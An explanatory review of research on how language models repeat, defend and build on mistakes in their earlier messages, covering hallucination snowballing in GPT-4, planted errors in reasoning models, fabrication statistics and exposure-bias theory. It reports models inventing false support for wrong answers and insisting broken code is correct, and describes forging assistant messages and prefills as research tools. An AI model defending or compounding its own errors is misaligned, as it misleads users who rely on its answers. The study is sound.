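# How Language Models Repeat, Defend and Build On Mistakes in Their Own Earlier Messages

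## What a language model sees of its own earlier messages

A large language model is a program that continues text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do software agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. When a model makes a mistake, the mistake stays in the text the model continues from. The model then often repeats the mistake, argues for it or reasons from it, sometimes even though it rejects the same statement in a new conversation. Researchers have described this effect within single answers, across messages in a conversation and over agent runs of many steps. Their names for it include hallucination snowballing, self-conditioning and pigeonholing.

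*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) opens with a case that many users of coding assistants will recognise. The assistant keeps proposing the same failed fix and insists that the code is correct. The user pastes in the error message several times, gives up, starts a new session and quickly gets a fix that works. Both sessions use the same model, and only the text it is given differs.

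### Tokens and next-token prediction

Models read and write text in tokens. A token can be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a single character. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb for English of about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, per token.

Given a sequence of tokens, a language model computes a probability for each token that could come next. This is usually written P(wᵢ | w₍<ᵢ₎), where wᵢ is the next token and w₍<ᵢ₎ is all the tokens before it. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, and other words less. The software around the model draws one token from this distribution, say "all", adds it to the end of the phrase and runs the model again on the longer text.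 Now "the" is the most likely next token. Repeating this loop produces an answer of any length, one token at a time.

A language model produces each token of an answer from its context, which is all the text available to it at that point, including the user's question and whatever the model has written so far. From the second token onwards, the answer therefore depends partly on the model's own earlier words, and no step in the process marks those words as provisional.

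A model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, do not change during a conversation. Developers set them in training, and, as Jurafsky and Martin point out, a prompt changes only the context and the activations, which are the intermediate values the network computes as it processes that context. A model that has just made an error has therefore not learned from it in the way it learned from its training data.

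### How a conversation becomes one string

Chat models keep no memory between calls. OpenAI describes each text-generation request as independent and stateless, and Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells developers to send the full conversation history every time. The chat application stores the transcript, adds each new user message to the end, and resends the whole transcript to the model, which processes it from the beginning.

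Both companies can also store the transcript on their own servers, so that a developer's program needs to send only the new message. The model still takes the earlier text as input, and OpenAI bills all of it as input tokens.

A transcript is a list of messages, whereas a model takes a single sequence of tokens. A chat template bridges the two. It is a fixed format that joins the messages together and marks each with a role label: "system" for the developer's instructions, "user", "assistant" for the model's side, and often "tool" for results that other software returns. Suppose a user asked whether 91 is a prime number, and the assistant wrongly said yes (91 is 7 × 13). The user now asks how many primes lie between 90 and 100. With the template's special tokens put into words, the model receives roughly this:

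> (*user message begins*) Is 91 a prime number? (*message ends*) (*assistant message begins*) Yes, 91 is prime. (*message ends*) (*user message begins*) How many primes are there between 90 and 100? (*message ends*) (*assistant message begins*)

The marker at the end makes a reply the likely continuation. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used open-source software library, warns that without it a model may continue the user's message instead. The guide also stresses that even after chat training, a model still just continues a sequence of tokens. The choice of markers is a convention, and two chat models built on the same base model, Mistral-7B, use different ones. Either model would perform far worse with the other's markers.

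### Genuine, edited and invented messages

The model may have generated the sentence "Yes, 91 is prime" in that string. Somebody may instead have substituted it for the model's original answer, "No, 91 is 7 × 13", or a programmer may have typed the entire exchange. If the strings are identical, the model computes the same probabilities for the next token in all three cases. Anthropic says that earlier assistant messages need not come from Claude, and the company's sample code includes one that the developer wrote by hand.

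For this reason, "assistant history" here means all earlier messages with the assistant label, whoever wrote them. A forged message can still be recognizable from its text, for instance if it has a style the model would never produce. But the string has no separate record of authorship to check this clue against.

Developers train reasoning models to write out a long chain of working, with checks and corrections, before they answer. A genuine earlier message may therefore come with its working, while an invented one has none. Whether the working stays in the context depends on the model. According to OpenAI, its models from before GPT-5.6 leave out the reasoning behind earlier messages by default, while the GPT-5.6 models include any that is available.

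According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the interface to Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 now checks that each block of the model's earlier reasoning comes back with the same messages that originally preceded it. If someone has edited those messages, the request fails, unless the developer has chosen to have the affected reasoning dropped. In that case, the model answers the edited conversation without that reasoning. The check is meant to stop outsiders from extracting Claude's reasoning to train other models. Researchers who edit a conversation to study the effect of earlier mistakes may therefore change what reasoning the model sees as well as the sentence they edited.

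A prefill is a kind of edit in which someone writes the start of the assistant's message and the model continues it. The template omits the marker that would end the message. In Anthropic's example, the user asks for the Latin word for "ant" and gives three lettered options, the prefill is "The answer is (", and the model adds the letter C. Developers use prefills mostly to fix the format of an answer. An experimenter can also start an answer with "Yes, 91 is prime, because" and see how the model finishes it.

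Prefills, which let a researcher write the start of an answer for the model to continue, are becoming less available. Claude models up to version 4.5 accept them, but later ones return an error. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) used mainly open models because most closed ones did not offer prefills. Results from experiments that put a mistake into the middle of an answer therefore apply mainly to open models and older closed ones. With current commercial models, researchers can still write a mistake into an earlier, finished message, because that doesn't require a prefill.

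### Where a mistake can stand, and what can follow it

A language model's mistake can affect the rest of the answer it appears in. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, asked GPT-4 whether New Hampshire had ever had a US senator who studied at the University of Pennsylvania. GPT-4 wrote yes and then named John P. Hale. Hale went to Bowdoin College, as GPT-4 itself stated when the researchers asked about him separately. The only text added between the question and Hale's name was GPT-4's own.

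A mistake can also be in an earlier turn, in which case the assistant's message has ended, the user has replied, and the model is starting a new message. The user may have objected to the mistake, or may have missed it and moved on. Nam and colleagues study the second case. They put a question and a wrong assistant answer in the history one to five times, then ask the question again without hinting that anything is wrong.

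Finally, a language model may see the log of its own work as an agent, which means that it runs in a loop with other software. The model writes an action, such as a command or a search, the software carries it out, and the result goes into the context for the next step. After an hour of work, the log may hold hundreds of the model's own decisions, and an early wrong one can affect all the rest. Real logs are messy, so Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, built a very simple substitute. The model gets a dictionary that lists five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. Each turn names one or more words, and the model must add their numbers to a running total.

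One addition error in this task makes every later total wrong, even if all the later additions are right. The researchers therefore score each turn by whether the model correctly updated the previous total, even if that total was wrong. This counts only new mistakes, whereas a simple count of wrong answers would also include inherited ones.

A model can repeat, build on, defend or correct an earlier mistake, wherever the mistake appears. Suppose a user asks about the primes between 90 and 100, and the model wrongly includes 91. The model repeats the error if the user asks about 91 again and it again says the number is prime. It builds on the error if it says there are two primes in the range, 91 and 97, when 97 is the only one. It defends the error if it offers support for it, for instance by stating that 7 does not divide 91. It corrects the error if it gives the factors of 91 and withdraws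 the earlier answer.

Models often combine these responses. GPT-4's remark about Senator Hale defended the "yes" and was also a new false claim. Both defending a mistake and building on it can produce what researchers call error snowballing, in which an early mistake leads a model to make further mistakes that it would not otherwise make. Building on a mistake is harder to spot than defending it, because an answer can rely on the mistake without mentioning it, as when a model answers the question about primes with only "two" and leaves out 91.

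A model can also correct a mistake without saying so. Tsui counts a correction whenever the model reaches the right final answer, as judged by a second model that compares the output with the known solution. This measure doesn't distinguish an open retraction from a silent change of answer, though the difference matters to a person who has already acted on the first answer.

### Planted errors, natural errors and the fresh context

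Experimenters can study natural errors, which the model produced in the ordinary way, or planted errors, which they wrote into the context themselves.

Natural errors are the ones users encounter, but they are hard to interpret because they occur mostly on questions the model finds difficult. When a model leaves such an error uncorrected, the earlier text may be influencing it, or the model may have no better answer. Tsui plants errors for this reason. An experimenter can plant a mistake on a question the model otherwise answers correctly, give the same mistake to a dozen different models, or move it within the context while keeping everything else fixed.

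Planted mistakes are less realistic than ones the model makes itself, and how much less depends on how the experimenter picks them. On problems with open-ended answers, Nam and colleagues run the model many times and plant its most common wrong answer, so the error is at least one it might have made. They plant a random wrong option for multiple-choice questions, and a random whole number between 0 and 100 for spatial puzzles that the model always solves. Tsui uses answers to trivial questions that are off by one, school mathematics solutions into which another model has inserted a faulty step, and 448 solutions that language models got wrong on their own. The errors in that last set arose naturally, but they are still planted for the models under test.

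Whichever kind of error a study uses, the result means little without a comparison with how often the model makes the same error when no earlier message contains it. Suppose a model calls 91 prime in 75 of 100 conversations where an earlier assistant message did so. If it also calls 91 prime in 70 of 100 conversations without that message, the message raised the rate by only five percentage points.

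The standard remedy is a fresh context, a new session in which the model sees the question without its earlier answers. Nam and colleagues compare answers that the model generates from the question alone, *x*, with answers that it generates from *x* and additional context, *c*, and attribute the difference to *c*. When *c* is the model's side of the conversation, consistency pressure is the shift in its answers towards what its earlier messages said. In the invented example of the number 91, this shift is 5 percentage points, not 75. Because models sample tokens at random, a single pair of answers can't establish the difference, so Nam and colleagues collect 50 answers per problem in the spatial puzzles.

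Researchers can also use a fresh context to test individual claims. Zhang and colleagues took the supporting claims from a model's wrong answers and asked the same model about them in a new session. When the model rejects a claim there, ignorance is not a good explanation for why it made the claim.

In long records, a fresh context isolates the effect of mistakes less well because it removes everything else too. Models tend to become less accurate as their context grows, even if all of it is correct. When Sinha and colleagues had models keep running totals, accuracy after a hundred turns of error-free history was lower than at the start. They therefore compare an error-free history with others of the same length that contain a chosen share of wrong totals, so that only the mistakes differ.

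## How one false statement leads to more within a single answer

GPT-4 named Senator Hale in support of a wrong "yes" while answering one of 1,500 questions that Zhang and colleagues wrote to bring out this kind of mistake. They called the pattern hallucination snowballing. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact.

There are three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. One set asks whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime, and the answer is always yes. Another asks whether a given US state ever had a senator who studied at a given college, and the answer is always no. Each question in the last set lists 12 one-way flights among 14 cities and asks whether a series of flights leads from one city to another, and the answer is again always no. Because each set has a single right answer, the researchers knew in advance that a model would have to invent factors of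 a prime, a senator's degree or a flight to support a wrong one. They could then pick out the invented claim and test it separately.

### An answer in the first token

When asked whether 9677 is prime, GPT-4 wrongly said no and claimed that 13 × 745 = 9677. The product is actually 9685. When asked separately whether 13 is a factor of 9677, GPT-4 correctly said no.

GPT-4 wrote "No" before it did any arithmetic. Any explanation that agreed with the "No" then had to give factors of 9677, which is prime, so the explanation could not be true. Both models nearly always answered before explaining, with GPT-4 beginning 95.67% of its answers with yes or no and ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) 98.40%.

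GPT-4 got 83% of the questions wrong and ChatGPT 60%. Both did worse than random guessing, so they must have favored the wrong answer. This is understandable for the prime-number questions, because only about one in nine numbers in that range is prime, which makes "no" a good guess about a number picked at random.

When Zhang and colleagues checked the false claims in new sessions, GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own and ChatGPT 67%. The version of the paper published in 2024 added an open model, Llama-2-70B-chat, which rejected 94%. These figures are averages over the three sets, and the rates varied widely between sets. ChatGPT rejected 97% of its invented flights but only 37% of its false factors. It failed to recognize most of the false factors even in a new session, and the researchers do not count those cases as snowballing.

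The check on primes has a weakness, because a model with a habit of saying no would give the same answers. It would wrongly say no when asked whether 9677 is prime, then correctly say no when asked whether 9677 is divisible by 13. In a March 2024 rerun of the tests, GPT-4 called 494 of the 500 primes composite and then rejected its own factors in 478 of those cases, which is close to what a model that always says no would do. The other two sets are better evidence, because there the model had to say yes first and no afterwards. In the original run, GPT-4 rejected 94% of its invented flights and 74% of its claims about senators.

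This evidence does not show whether the early "yes" or "no" caused the false claims. The more direct test is to have the model work through the problem before it answers.

### What a model can compute in one step

Most current language models are transformers, networks that pass the text through a fixed number of layers to compute each token. Each layer can do many operations in parallel, but the number of layers limits how many can be done in sequence, each using the previous one's result. Finding a route between cities requires such a sequence, because the model has to find the cities it can reach from the start, then the cities it can reach from those, and so on. The model can get around the limit by writing down intermediate results, since it goes through all the layers again for each new token and can use the earlier results in the context.

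Zhang and colleagues rely on Merrill and Sabharwal's (2023) proof that in a single step, a transformer with limited numerical precision can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are roughly the problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve, however long the input. If some widely held conjectures in complexity theory are true, TC⁰ does not include finding connections in a graph or testing whether a number is prime.

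The theorem applies only above some level of difficulty, and nobody has shown that questions about 14 cities or a five-digit number are above it for GPT-4. The theorem also doesn't cover the senator questions, which require searching through many people for one who meets two conditions. The best evidence that one step was too few for all these questions is how much the models improved when they had more steps.

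### What "let's think step by step" fixed

Adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" to a question made the models write their working before the answer. GPT-4's error rate fell from 83% to 4% and ChatGPT's from 60% to 9%, and neither made any mistakes about senators. Their weights hadn't changed, so most of their original errors must have come from answering before working through the question. Zhang and colleagues found no overall benefit for Llama-2-70B-chat, which had an error rate of 67% with and without the sentence.

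The remaining errors still tended to snowball, now within the steps the model wrote out before its answer. In one flight problem, ChatGPT wrote that city E had three outgoing flights when it had two, and then made up a third to match. GPT-4 still made 58 mistakes, and 55 of them included a claim that it rejected when asked about it separately.

The improvement also depended on the questions being simple. For the 2024 version, Zhang and colleagues combined three problems into one, for instance by asking whether any of three numbers was not prime. Even when told to think step by step, GPT-4 got 57% of the combined questions wrong and ChatGPT 60%. Having three chances to fail explains only some of the increase. GPT-4 had misjudged 7.4% of single primes, so if its errors on the three numbers were independent, it would get about 21% of the combined prime questions wrong. It got 70% wrong. The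 researchers read the outputs and found that the models had gone back to committing to an answer before working through the problem.

Changing how the software picks tokens did not help either. Raising the temperature, which makes less likely tokens come up more often, hardly changed error rates. The researchers also tried beam search with Llama-2, since it keeps several candidate continuations and so might recover from a bad first word. It reduced errors on the questions about primes and increased them on those about senators, leaving the average unchanged.

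### Wrong first steps in reasoning models

With reasoning models, a premature yes or no should rarely be the trouble. A mistake early in the working still can be.

Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, studied this with 60 problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition. They collected 64 solutions per problem from each of two small open models, Qwen3-8B and a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. They cut off every solution after the first approach, which they took to end where the model wrote "Alternatively", and made the model answer at that point. Where this early answer was wrong, the accuracy of the full solutions was 40% lower on average. Wrong early answers may be more common on hard problems, but difficulty can't explain the whole drop, which was 43% among the hardest problems and still 33% among the easiest.

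Liao and colleagues also planted errors, which is a more direct test of cause. They took the text of a correct solution, removed the sentences that announced the answer, and changed the answer by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared. The model got this text as the start of its own reasoning, followed by the word "Alternatively". The DeepSeek model finished correctly 94.8% of the time with the unaltered text and 28.5% with the altered text. Qwen3-8B fell from 71.4% to 37.0%, even though it wrote around 8,000 more tokens in both cases, which was ample length to find the error. The planted text was close to a finished solution, which probably made the models unusually likely to copy it. On a larger test that the same researchers built from faulty first steps, eight open reasoning models lost at most 11.4% in accuracy.

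Whether reasoning models can reject such passages when asked about them separately, as GPT-4 could, depends on the passage. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, also derived from DeepSeek-R1, some reasoning that solved an entirely different question. Most of the models could tell that it was irrelevant, but they tended to continue with it when it was placed in their own reasoning. When the reasoning addressed the right question but got it wrong, the models were poor at both recognising this and recovering from it. They judged the faulty solution much less accurately than they solved the question from scratch, so in this case the problem starts with recognising the error. Ending the inserted text with "But wait, let me think again" helped considerably with these wrong solutions,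 though the models remained less accurate than when they started from scratch.

When a model reflects on a false claim in its chain of reasoning, it can also end up reinforcing the claim, as *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) describes. Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to make errors and to correct them. A review, *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026), argues that a fair test has to count both the errors and the corrections.

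### Does a biography snowball?

A model answering a yes/no question gives a verdict that it must then justify, but most long answers have no such verdict. Zhang and colleagues suspected that one mistake also triggers others in open-ended text, but they did not test this.

In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) split GPT-4o's biographies of 183 people into single claims and checked each claim against Wikipedia and Google. In biographies of about 100 words, 94.5% of the claims were supported, compared with 90.5% in those of about 500 words. Snowballing, where one false statement leads to more, would produce such a decline. But the errors showed little clustering. The correlation between whether one claim was correct and whether the next was correct was only about 0.1, and it was close to zero for claims further apart.

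Next, Zhao and colleagues falsified the opening sentence, for instance by changing Harrison Ford's birth date from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943, and had GPT-4o continue. The accuracy of the second sentence fell from 92.0% to 91.5%, but the accuracy of everything after the first sentence rose from 90.8% to 91.2%. They conclude that the model mostly runs out of facts it knows well. To support this, they show that 400 words on one part of a person's life contained more errors than 400 words split between two parts.

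The experiment convincingly shows that a false sentence does not make GPT-4o less accurate about everything else. It is weaker evidence about claims that depend on the false one, because little in the rest of a biography depends on a birthday that is off by a year, whereas an explanation that follows the word "No" builds on that answer.

### Measuring a model against a stronger one

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) comes to nearly the opposite conclusion about long answers. It covers three families of open models (Qwen3, OLMo-3 and Llama 3) with reasoning switched off. Claude, with access to web search, split most of the answers into claims and marked each as supported or unsupported. The paper calls the unsupported claims fabrications.

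The analysis compares the model token by token with a larger model, usually from the same family, which serves as the reference. For each token *x* that could come next, the disagreement between them is

δ(x) = log p_M(x) − log p_O(x)

where p_M is the model's probability for the token and p_O the reference model's. A positive δ means that the model rates the token as more likely than the reference does. Averaged over the tokens the model might write, δ equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p_M‖p_O), a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The average of δ² then splits in two:

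E[δ²] = KL(p_M‖p_O)² + Var[δ]

Chakrabarti calls the KL term "bias" and the variance "risk". Suppose a model has to give a year of birth and puts 50% on 1942 and 50% on 1943, while the reference puts 90% on 1942 and 10% on 1943. Then δ is −0.59 for 1942 and +1.61 for 1943. The average is 0.51, so the squared bias is 0.26. The variance is 1.21, more than four times as large. The two models disagree little on average, but 1943 is a far worse choice than 1942.

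The bias can be split further into H(p_M, p_O) − H(p_M). The first term measures how unlikely the model's choices are under the reference model. The second is the entropy of the model's own distribution, which measures its uncertainty (0.69 in the example), and it is the only one of these quantities that can be computed without a reference model. Chakrabarti's conclusion that a model therefore cannot estimate its own risk is too strong. If a model puts all its probability on one token, the variance is zero whatever the reference predicts, so the model's certainty carries some information about risk. The split is also an identity that holds for any two distributions, and the reference is just a bigger model that makes its own mistakes, so only measurements can show how the formula relates to fabrications.

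All three quantities jump at the first unsupported claim in an answer. In Qwen3-8B, the uncertainty rises from 0.57 to 1.39, and the square root of the variance from 0.75 to 1.51. The uncertainty then falls back by half of that increase within a fifth of a token, while the risk takes 4.4 tokens to fall back by half of its own. Chakrabarti explains the difference this way: the model picks one of several doubtful options, the choice becomes part of the context, and fluent text is easy to predict from there even if the choice was wrong. The measurements fit this explanation, but the difference lasts only a few words. In Qwen3-8B, both the uncertainty and the risk settle about a tenth above their earlier levels. In the three smaller Qwen3 models, the uncertainty stays further above its earlier level than the risk does.

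Semantic entropy is a method that detects fabrications by generating many answers to the same prompt and measuring how much they disagree. Fabrications that directly followed another one scored 28–34% lower than the first in a run. This could mean that a model becomes wrongly confident after a mistake. However, as Chakrabarti applied the method, a claim also scores low if the other answers don't mention it, which is likely for minor details deep in an answer.

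### Are bigger models less reliable?

Chakrabarti's abstract opens with the statement that bigger language models are less reliable. One basis for this is the relative risk, the chance that a claim is unsupported if the claim before it was unsupported, divided by the same chance if the claim before it was supported. It rises from 1.08 in the smallest Qwen3 model to 1.71 in Qwen3-8B. Those ratios come from "mixed" answers, which have at least one claim of each kind. This excludes topics on which a model gets everything right or everything wrong, which would inflate the ratio. The table gives the rates behind the ratios for both samples, with model sizes in billions of parameters.

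| Qwen3 model | Answers included | Unsupported after a supported claim | Unsupported after an unsupported claim | Difference in points | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | mixed | 74% | 80% | 6 | 1.08 |
| 1.7B | mixed | 48% | 68% | 20 | 1.40 |
| 4B | mixed | 39% | 60% | 21 | 1.54 |
| 8B | mixed | 29% | 50% | 21 | 1.71 |
| 0.6B | all | 74% | 95% | 21 | 1.28 |
| 1.7B | all | 44% | 84% | 40 | 1.93 |
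| 4B | all | 33% | 75% | 42 | 2.25 |
| 8B | all | 23% | 65% | 42 | 2.85 |

In both samples, larger models fabricate less often, even immediately after a fabrication. The relative risk, which is the fabrication rate after an unsupported claim divided by the rate after a supported one, rises with model size because the rate after a supported claim falls proportionally faster. A model that fabricates 74% of the time after a supported claim can't have a relative risk above 1.35, because no rate can exceed 100%. The gap between the two rates, in percentage points, hardly changes from 1.7 billion parameters upwards.

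The differences also show that this paper's numbers are much closer to those of the GPT-4o paper than its conclusions are. In a long series with a steady error rate, the difference between the two rates equals the correlation between neighbouring claims. The 21-point difference for Qwen3-8B therefore corresponds to a correlation of about 0.21, compared with the 0.1 that Zhao and colleagues measured. Their calculation subtracts each answer's own error rate, which removes more of the influence of hard topics.

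The headline also rests on how much errors increase from the start of an answer to its end. On 401 open-ended prompts, Chakrabarti estimates that fabrications become 14% more frequent over the course of an answer from the smallest Qwen3 model and 153% more frequent over one from the largest, which has 32 billion parameters. But the largest model starts at a much lower rate. These increases take it from 11% to about 28%, and the smallest from 63% to about 72%. In all three model families and on all three sets of prompts, the largest model finishes with a lower rate than the smallest.

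The paper's most striking figure, a 39-fold growth in this build-up, compares two Qwen3 models writing biographies. The 1.7-billion-parameter model started with 90% of its claims unsupported, so its rate could not have grown by more than 11%, and it grew by 6%. The 32-billion-parameter model's rate grew by 230%, from 14% to roughly 45%. That rise is also large in absolute terms, about 32 points against 5, and is a reason to be wary of the later parts of a long answer from a capable model, although the larger model's rate was still well below the smaller one's.

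Bigger models don't always do better. On topics taken from real conversations between users and chatbots, the unsupported share reached about 85% by the end of Qwen3-32B's answers, compared with about 70% for Qwen3-14B. *PHRBench* (2026), a test of 18 models, puts the false statement in the prompt, so it measures the effect of false context in general and not of a model's own words. Compared with a truthful statement, a false one lowered accuracy on science and coding questions by 7.7 points on average. In several model families, the bigger models lost more accuracy. GPT-5.2 lost the most of any model, falling from 61.6% to 44.7%. Most bigger models still scored higher than smaller ones in the same family, but Qwen3-32B was again an exception, scoring 41.0% with the false statement compared with 43.8% for Qwen3-8B.

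### Intervening after a fabrication

That fabrications follow one another doesn't show that one causes the next. A model may know a lot about an actor's films and little about the actor's childhood, and its errors will then cluster in the paragraph on childhood. Chakrabarti therefore tried to break the chain by changing the model's probabilities while it was writing. The larger model ran alongside. Whenever it strongly favoured a token that the smaller model underrated, the program replaced the smaller model's distribution, for two tokens at a time, with

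q(x) ∝ p_M(x) · exp(−λ(δ(x) − μ)² + νδ(x))

Here μ is the average of δ. The squared term makes a token less likely the further its δ lies from μ, and λ sets the strength of this effect. This reduces the spread of the disagreement, while the program chooses ν to keep the average of δ at μ.

The share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell from 35% to 13% in Qwen3-8B and from 22% to 9% in Qwen3-14B. Across six models from the three families, the reduction ranged from 35% to 74%. Widening the spread did not reduce fabrications in the Qwen3 and OLMo models, which suggests that disturbing the text alone does not reduce them.

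These effects are large, but the experiment is small. The Qwen3 and OLMo results rest on about 20 answers per model, and Chakrabarti reports the best of several settings for each model, chosen after seeing the results. The method also needs a stronger model at every step. Steering away from tokens to which the stronger model assigns almost no probability passes on some of that model's knowledge, even if the average disagreement is held fixed. Chakrabarti replies that the formula suppresses unusually good tokens as well as unusually bad ones, and presents the figures as an upper limit on what such a control could achieve.

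Chakrabarti also tested snowballing more directly, by taking answers with two unsupported claims in a row and applying the change only to the words between them. This prevented 21–60% of the second fabrications, depending on the model and the setting. However, the experiment used only answers in which the second claim was false, so some of those claims would have come out true in any rewrite. In Qwen3-8B the change prevented 33–39%, but the table above suggests that about half of the claims that follow a fabrication in that model's mixed answers are supported anyway. This comparison is rough because the two samples differ and each setting had only 15 to 31 cases. Showing that the narrower spread caused the improvement would require a control in which the model rewrites the passage without the change.

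## Why next-token prediction favours agreement with earlier text

Someone who has mistakenly written that 91 is prime will probably go on to count it among the primes. A model that learns to predict human text learns this regularity and then applies it to text it wrote itself. Researchers have also proposed that models build on their own mistakes because they get little practice at continuing flawed text, because they can treat their own guesses as evidence, and because they copy patterns from the context. These explanations could all be true, but they lead to different predictions about which mistakes spread and what would stop them.

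### Inferring the author

Working out who is writing a text helps to predict the rest of it. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) demonstrates this with an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, a third believe another set, and the rest believe both sets, even where they conflict. Each article has one unnamed author. Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 of these articles, each ten statements long, and had it write new ones. Most of the new articles kept to a single set, with 31% using only the first and 33% only the second, while 36% mixed the two. A simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy.

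A predictor that doesn't know who is writing has to average over the possibilities:

P(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎) = Σ_τ P(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎, τ) · P(τ | x₍<ₜ₎)

Here τ is the type of author. The last factor is the probability of that type given the text so far, and the factor before it is the probability that such an author would write xₜ next. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) describes these steps as inferring a hidden variable and conditioning on it. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) shows that models trained on a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are fairly simple random processes, can learn from examples in their context this way. Real text is much messier, so the formula is an idealisation.

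Suppose that 90% of authors are careful and get 2% of their statements wrong, while 10% are careless and get 40% wrong. Before reading anything, the model should predict an error rate of 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 40% = 5.8%. Careless authors account for 4 of those 5.8 percentage points, so when the model reads an error, the probability that the author is careless rises from 10% to 69%, and the expected error rate for the next statement rises to 28%. A second error raises it to 39%, close to the careless authors' 40%. Undoing the effect of one error takes about six correct statements in a row. The model could have the right answer available and still predict a wrong one, because its task is to predict what this author would write.

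If the model generates text by sampling from these predictions, errors cluster but don't become more frequent. An error in the first statement raises the risk of an error in the second to 28%, while a correct first statement lowers it to 4.4%. These effects cancel out exactly, so over many texts the tenth statement is wrong 5.8% of the time, just like the first. Inference about the author therefore can't by itself explain why fabrications became more frequent over the course of the long answers Chakrabarti studied.

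Developers fine-tune chat models to write like one careful author, which should weaken the effect of a single error. If one author in a thousand is careless, one error raises the expected error rate from 2.0% to 2.7%, a second raises it to 13%, and a third to 36%. A chat model's accuracy might therefore barely change after one mistake but drop quickly after several.

There is some evidence that real models make such inferences. Andreas describes a test with questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. With a standard prompt, models answered about 38% of them truthfully. This rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20% when it contained conspiracy theories. None of the prompts contained information about the questions. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) proposes that models group similar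 authors into personas, which they can use to tell true statements from false ones.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced Codex, an early OpenAI programming model that wrote more bugs when its prompt contained buggy code. The researchers doubted that unfamiliar input was the cause, since Codex had been trained on plenty of buggy code.

An author's type can also include particular beliefs. Andreas imagines a model that has, by chance, begun a sentence with "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". To continue plausibly, the model has to predict what else a person with this belief would say. Inferring the author's type can therefore lead a model to argue for a specific false claim, as well as to write sloppier text.

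### Training on other people's text, continuing its own

During pretraining, a model predicts each token of a document from the tokens before it. If it gets one wrong, the next prediction still uses the original text. When the model generates an answer, it has to continue from whatever it wrote, including any mistakes. This mismatch is usually called exposure bias, a name that *Alleviate Exposure Bias in Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021) credits to Ranzato and colleagues (2016). *Beyond Error Propagation in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) distinguishes exposure bias from error propagation, the accumulation of errors that it can cause.

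Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues proposed an early remedy in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015). Before predicting each token in training, the model sees either the true previous token or one it generated itself, chosen at random. The true token is more likely to be chosen early in training, and the model's own token is more likely later. This raised an image-captioning model's score from 28.8 to 30.6 on BLEU-4, which measures overlap with captions written by people. Training on the model's own tokens from the start gave a score of only 11.2. Mixing in random words gave 29.2, so part of the gain came from noise in general rather than from practice with the model's own mistakes.

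Researchers in imitation learning, who train programs to copy an expert's actions, had already met the problem in tasks such as driving. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) starts from the result that a program which departs from the expert's choice with probability ε, in situations the expert encounters, can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the intuition. A program that leaves the road is in a situation that the expert never demonstrated, and in the worst case it never gets back. In that case, the first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹, and the program gets that step and all later ones wrong. With ε = 1%, it gets an average of 0.5 steps wrong out of 10, 2.0 out of 20 and 37 out of 100. If each mistake affected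 only its own step, the average would be 1 out of 100.

Ross and colleagues let the program act, asked the expert what to do in the situations the program reached, and retrained it on all the data collected so far. With this method, called DAgger, the number of mistakes grows only in proportion to the number of steps, T, if the expert can recover from a single mistake within a few steps.

It is unclear how much of this applies to language models. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) shows that, under certain conditions, ordinary imitation need not get worse with length. Its guarantees apply to the logarithmic loss, which language models also minimise in pretraining, but they are weaker when the expert doesn't always act the same way in the same situation, as with writers. *Unlikelihood Tuning on Negative Samples Amazingly Improves Zero-Shot Translation* (2023) summarises earlier work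 reporting that language models can also recover to some extent without special training.

Recent theory treats steps of reasoning in a similar way. *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification* (2026) splits the error at step t into two parts:

ê⁽ᵗ⁾ = e⁽ᵗ⁾ + Δ⁽ᵗ⁾

The first part, e⁽ᵗ⁾, is the error the model would make if all earlier steps were correct, and Δ⁽ᵗ⁾ is the change that comes from continuing its own steps. An experimenter who swaps a correct history for a flawed one is trying to measure something like Δ⁽ᵗ⁾. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) goes further and assumes that every past error adds a fixed amount to the risk of later ones. If each step has a failure rate of q when everything before it is correct, this gives

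qₜ ≈ q(1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹

where c is the strength of the effect. With q = 1% and c = 0.05, the failure rate reaches 11% at step 50. The paper offers this only as a rough intuition and doesn't fit it to data. The growth depends on an assumption that inference about the author would violate, namely that a run of correct steps does nothing to lower the risk.

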